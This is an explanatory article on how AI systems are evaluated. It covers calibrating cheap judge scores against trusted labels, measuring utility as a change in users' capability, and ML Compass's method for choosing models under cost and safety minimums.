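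Even after calibration, confidence intervals contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time when they ignored the uncertainty from estimating the relationship between the scores on a small sample. Landesberg and Narayan raised this to close to 95% by refitting the calibration on thousands of resampled datasets and correcting for its average error on the labelled answers.

The check passed for three systems and failed for the one told to be unhelpful, whose calibrated score was 0.31 too high. Its corrected score was about 0.48, well below the others at around 0.75, so the ranking was right despite the error. An evaluator using that score to decide whether the system met a minimum standard could have approved it when it should have failed. A separate test on code found that GPT-4o mini overrated its own programs by 0.065, even after calibration.

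Companies would like to avoid new tests altogether by reweighting logged answers from the old system to resemble those of a new one. This method ordered only 47% of pairs correctly, no better than guessing. The old system rarely wrote the kinds of answers typical of systems that differed substantially from it, and the estimated probabilities used for reweighting were also unreliable.

All these results measure agreement with GPT-5. They show that a small sample can recover an expensive judge's average scores, but not that those scores match users' interests. In real use, Landesberg and Narayan intend the trusted labels to come from human experts or business outcomes, which may be noisier and slower to collect.

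### One calibration for each target

The method calibrates to a single target. If the trusted labels record a pharmacist's overall judgement, the result estimates the pharmacist's average utility, and more calibration to those labels won't make it estimate the patient's. An evaluator who wants an attribute vector needs separate trusted labels for correctness, grounding, completeness, harm and cost. With 100 labels per attribute for each of five systems, the total is 2,500, although one expert could supply several labels for the same answer.

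Those labels can serve every stakeholder whose utility is a weighted sum of the attributes. Average utility is then the same weighted sum of the average attributes, so the evaluator can apply the patient's and the pharmacist's weights to one set of calibrated averages. This fails for a patient who sees no value in completeness when an answer is wrong. For that patient, the evaluator would also need a calibrated estimate of how often answers are both correct and complete, or would have to collect utility labels directly.

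Averages can also hide errors that differ between groups of users. Suppose a judge overrates answers to patients by 0.1 and underrates answers to pharmacists by 0.1. If each group asks half of the questions, the average error is zero and the system passes the check. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge this limit and suggest testing the errors at different score levels. Testing them separately for each stakeholder group would address this example more directly.

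The mix of answers in the labelled sample also affects the estimate. In a separate experiment on pairwise votes, one answer won 51% of comparisons in the test data. The estimate was 0.14 too low when that answer won 30% of comparisons in the calibration sample, and 0.14 too high when it won 70%. A company that collects trusted labels mostly from complaints could make the same kind of error.

### Utility as a change in capability

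Calibration doesn't determine which outcome deserves the trusted labels. In their proposal of May 2026, Mondal and Bhardwaj argue for outcomes in people's lives. Their definition of utility as a change in capability can be written

U = C_after − C_before,

where C is the capability vector, and each stakeholder, goal and setting has its own.

The measured effect of an AI assistant depends on the baseline. Suppose an engineer solves 60% of a set of test problems before getting an assistant. A year later, the engineer solves 85% with the assistant and 50% without it. The assistant now adds 35 points to the engineer's score, but the engineer's unaided score has fallen by 10 points. A company that cares about this year's output may value the first figure most, while the engineer may care more about the second when looking for another job.

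Mondal and Bhardwaj use "temporal collapse" for the mistake of treating assisted performance as lasting ability, and "distributional concealment" for averages that hide harm to particular groups. They review 28 deployments in which benchmark results and usefulness diverged. In one, a widely used hospital model for detecting sepsis missed 67% of cases and raised alerts for 18% of patients, despite strong results in its developer's validation.

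The cases support the complaint about benchmarks more than they support the proposed remedy. Mondal and Bhardwaj chose examples of failure, so the cases can't show how often good benchmark scores lead to good outcomes. The authors illustrate their framework with an imaginary company that plans to give a coding assistant to 5,000 engineers. The vendor reports that the assistant passes 89% of coding tests and speeds up work by 32%. Under the framework, the company would also assess the effects on junior engineers' skills, security engineers' workload and the people who use the software. The example is a plan for an evaluation and has no measured outcomes.

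A before-and-after comparison also mixes the assistant's effect with everything else that happened that year. If similar engineers without the assistant improved from 60% to 70%, the assistant's effect on unaided ability is −20 points, not −10. Mondal and Bhardwaj describe utility as a counterfactual change, the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. Measuring that difference for lasting effects usually requires a control group. A company could run a controlled trial for a few important decisions, but not for every new model version.

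### Learning utility to choose a model

A buyer who can't wait a year for outcomes can learn a utility function from shorter interactions. *ML Compass* (Digalakis, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) combines such a function with constraints on cost and compliance. It assumes three stakeholders: users, who want useful answers; business leaders, who pay for them; and regulators or internal safety teams, who set minimum standards.

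The method works in four steps:

1. It reduces many benchmark results for each model to a few capability measures.
2. It estimates the best combinations of capability that are available at each cost.
3. From data on interactions, it learns how much each capability matters for a given type of user or task.
4. It finds the ideal combination within the limits and recommends available models accordingly.

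In effect, the rule applies a minimum safety score for regulators and then trades off the users' utility against cost. Suppose three models have user utilities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, costs of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and safety scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. A minimum safety score of 0.7 excludes the first model, although it is the most useful. If each unit of cost subtracts 0.2 from utility, the second model beats the third by 0.79 to 0.78. If it subtracts 0.3, the third beats the second by 0.77 to 0.76.

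In the theory, the ideal model under a linear utility function has some capabilities at the minimum that compliance rules require, some at the highest feasible level and the rest in between. Raising a minimum that already limits the choice of model can reduce the capabilities in between, by an amount that depends on how easily one capability can substitute for another. For example, a regulator who requires more explanation may get less accuracy for the same money.

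Digalakis and colleagues tested the method on conversations from PRISM and on a medical dataset built with HealthBench's rubrics. They report that its recommendations "can differ materially" from rankings based on capability alone. Accounting for cost and minimum standards would produce some difference anyway, so this isn't evidence that the learned utility is accurate. A more demanding test would apply the same costs and minimum standards to both methods, then compare user satisfaction with the models each one chose.

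The outcomes in both datasets are also judgements of answers. PRISM records participants' ratings, and HealthBench applies criteria that physicians wrote, so neither shows whether anyone's health or decisions improved. A hospital could instead fit the utility function to records of corrected prescriptions or repeat visits. It would need these records for several models, because the failure to rank systems from logged answers suggests that one model's records predict another's results poorly.
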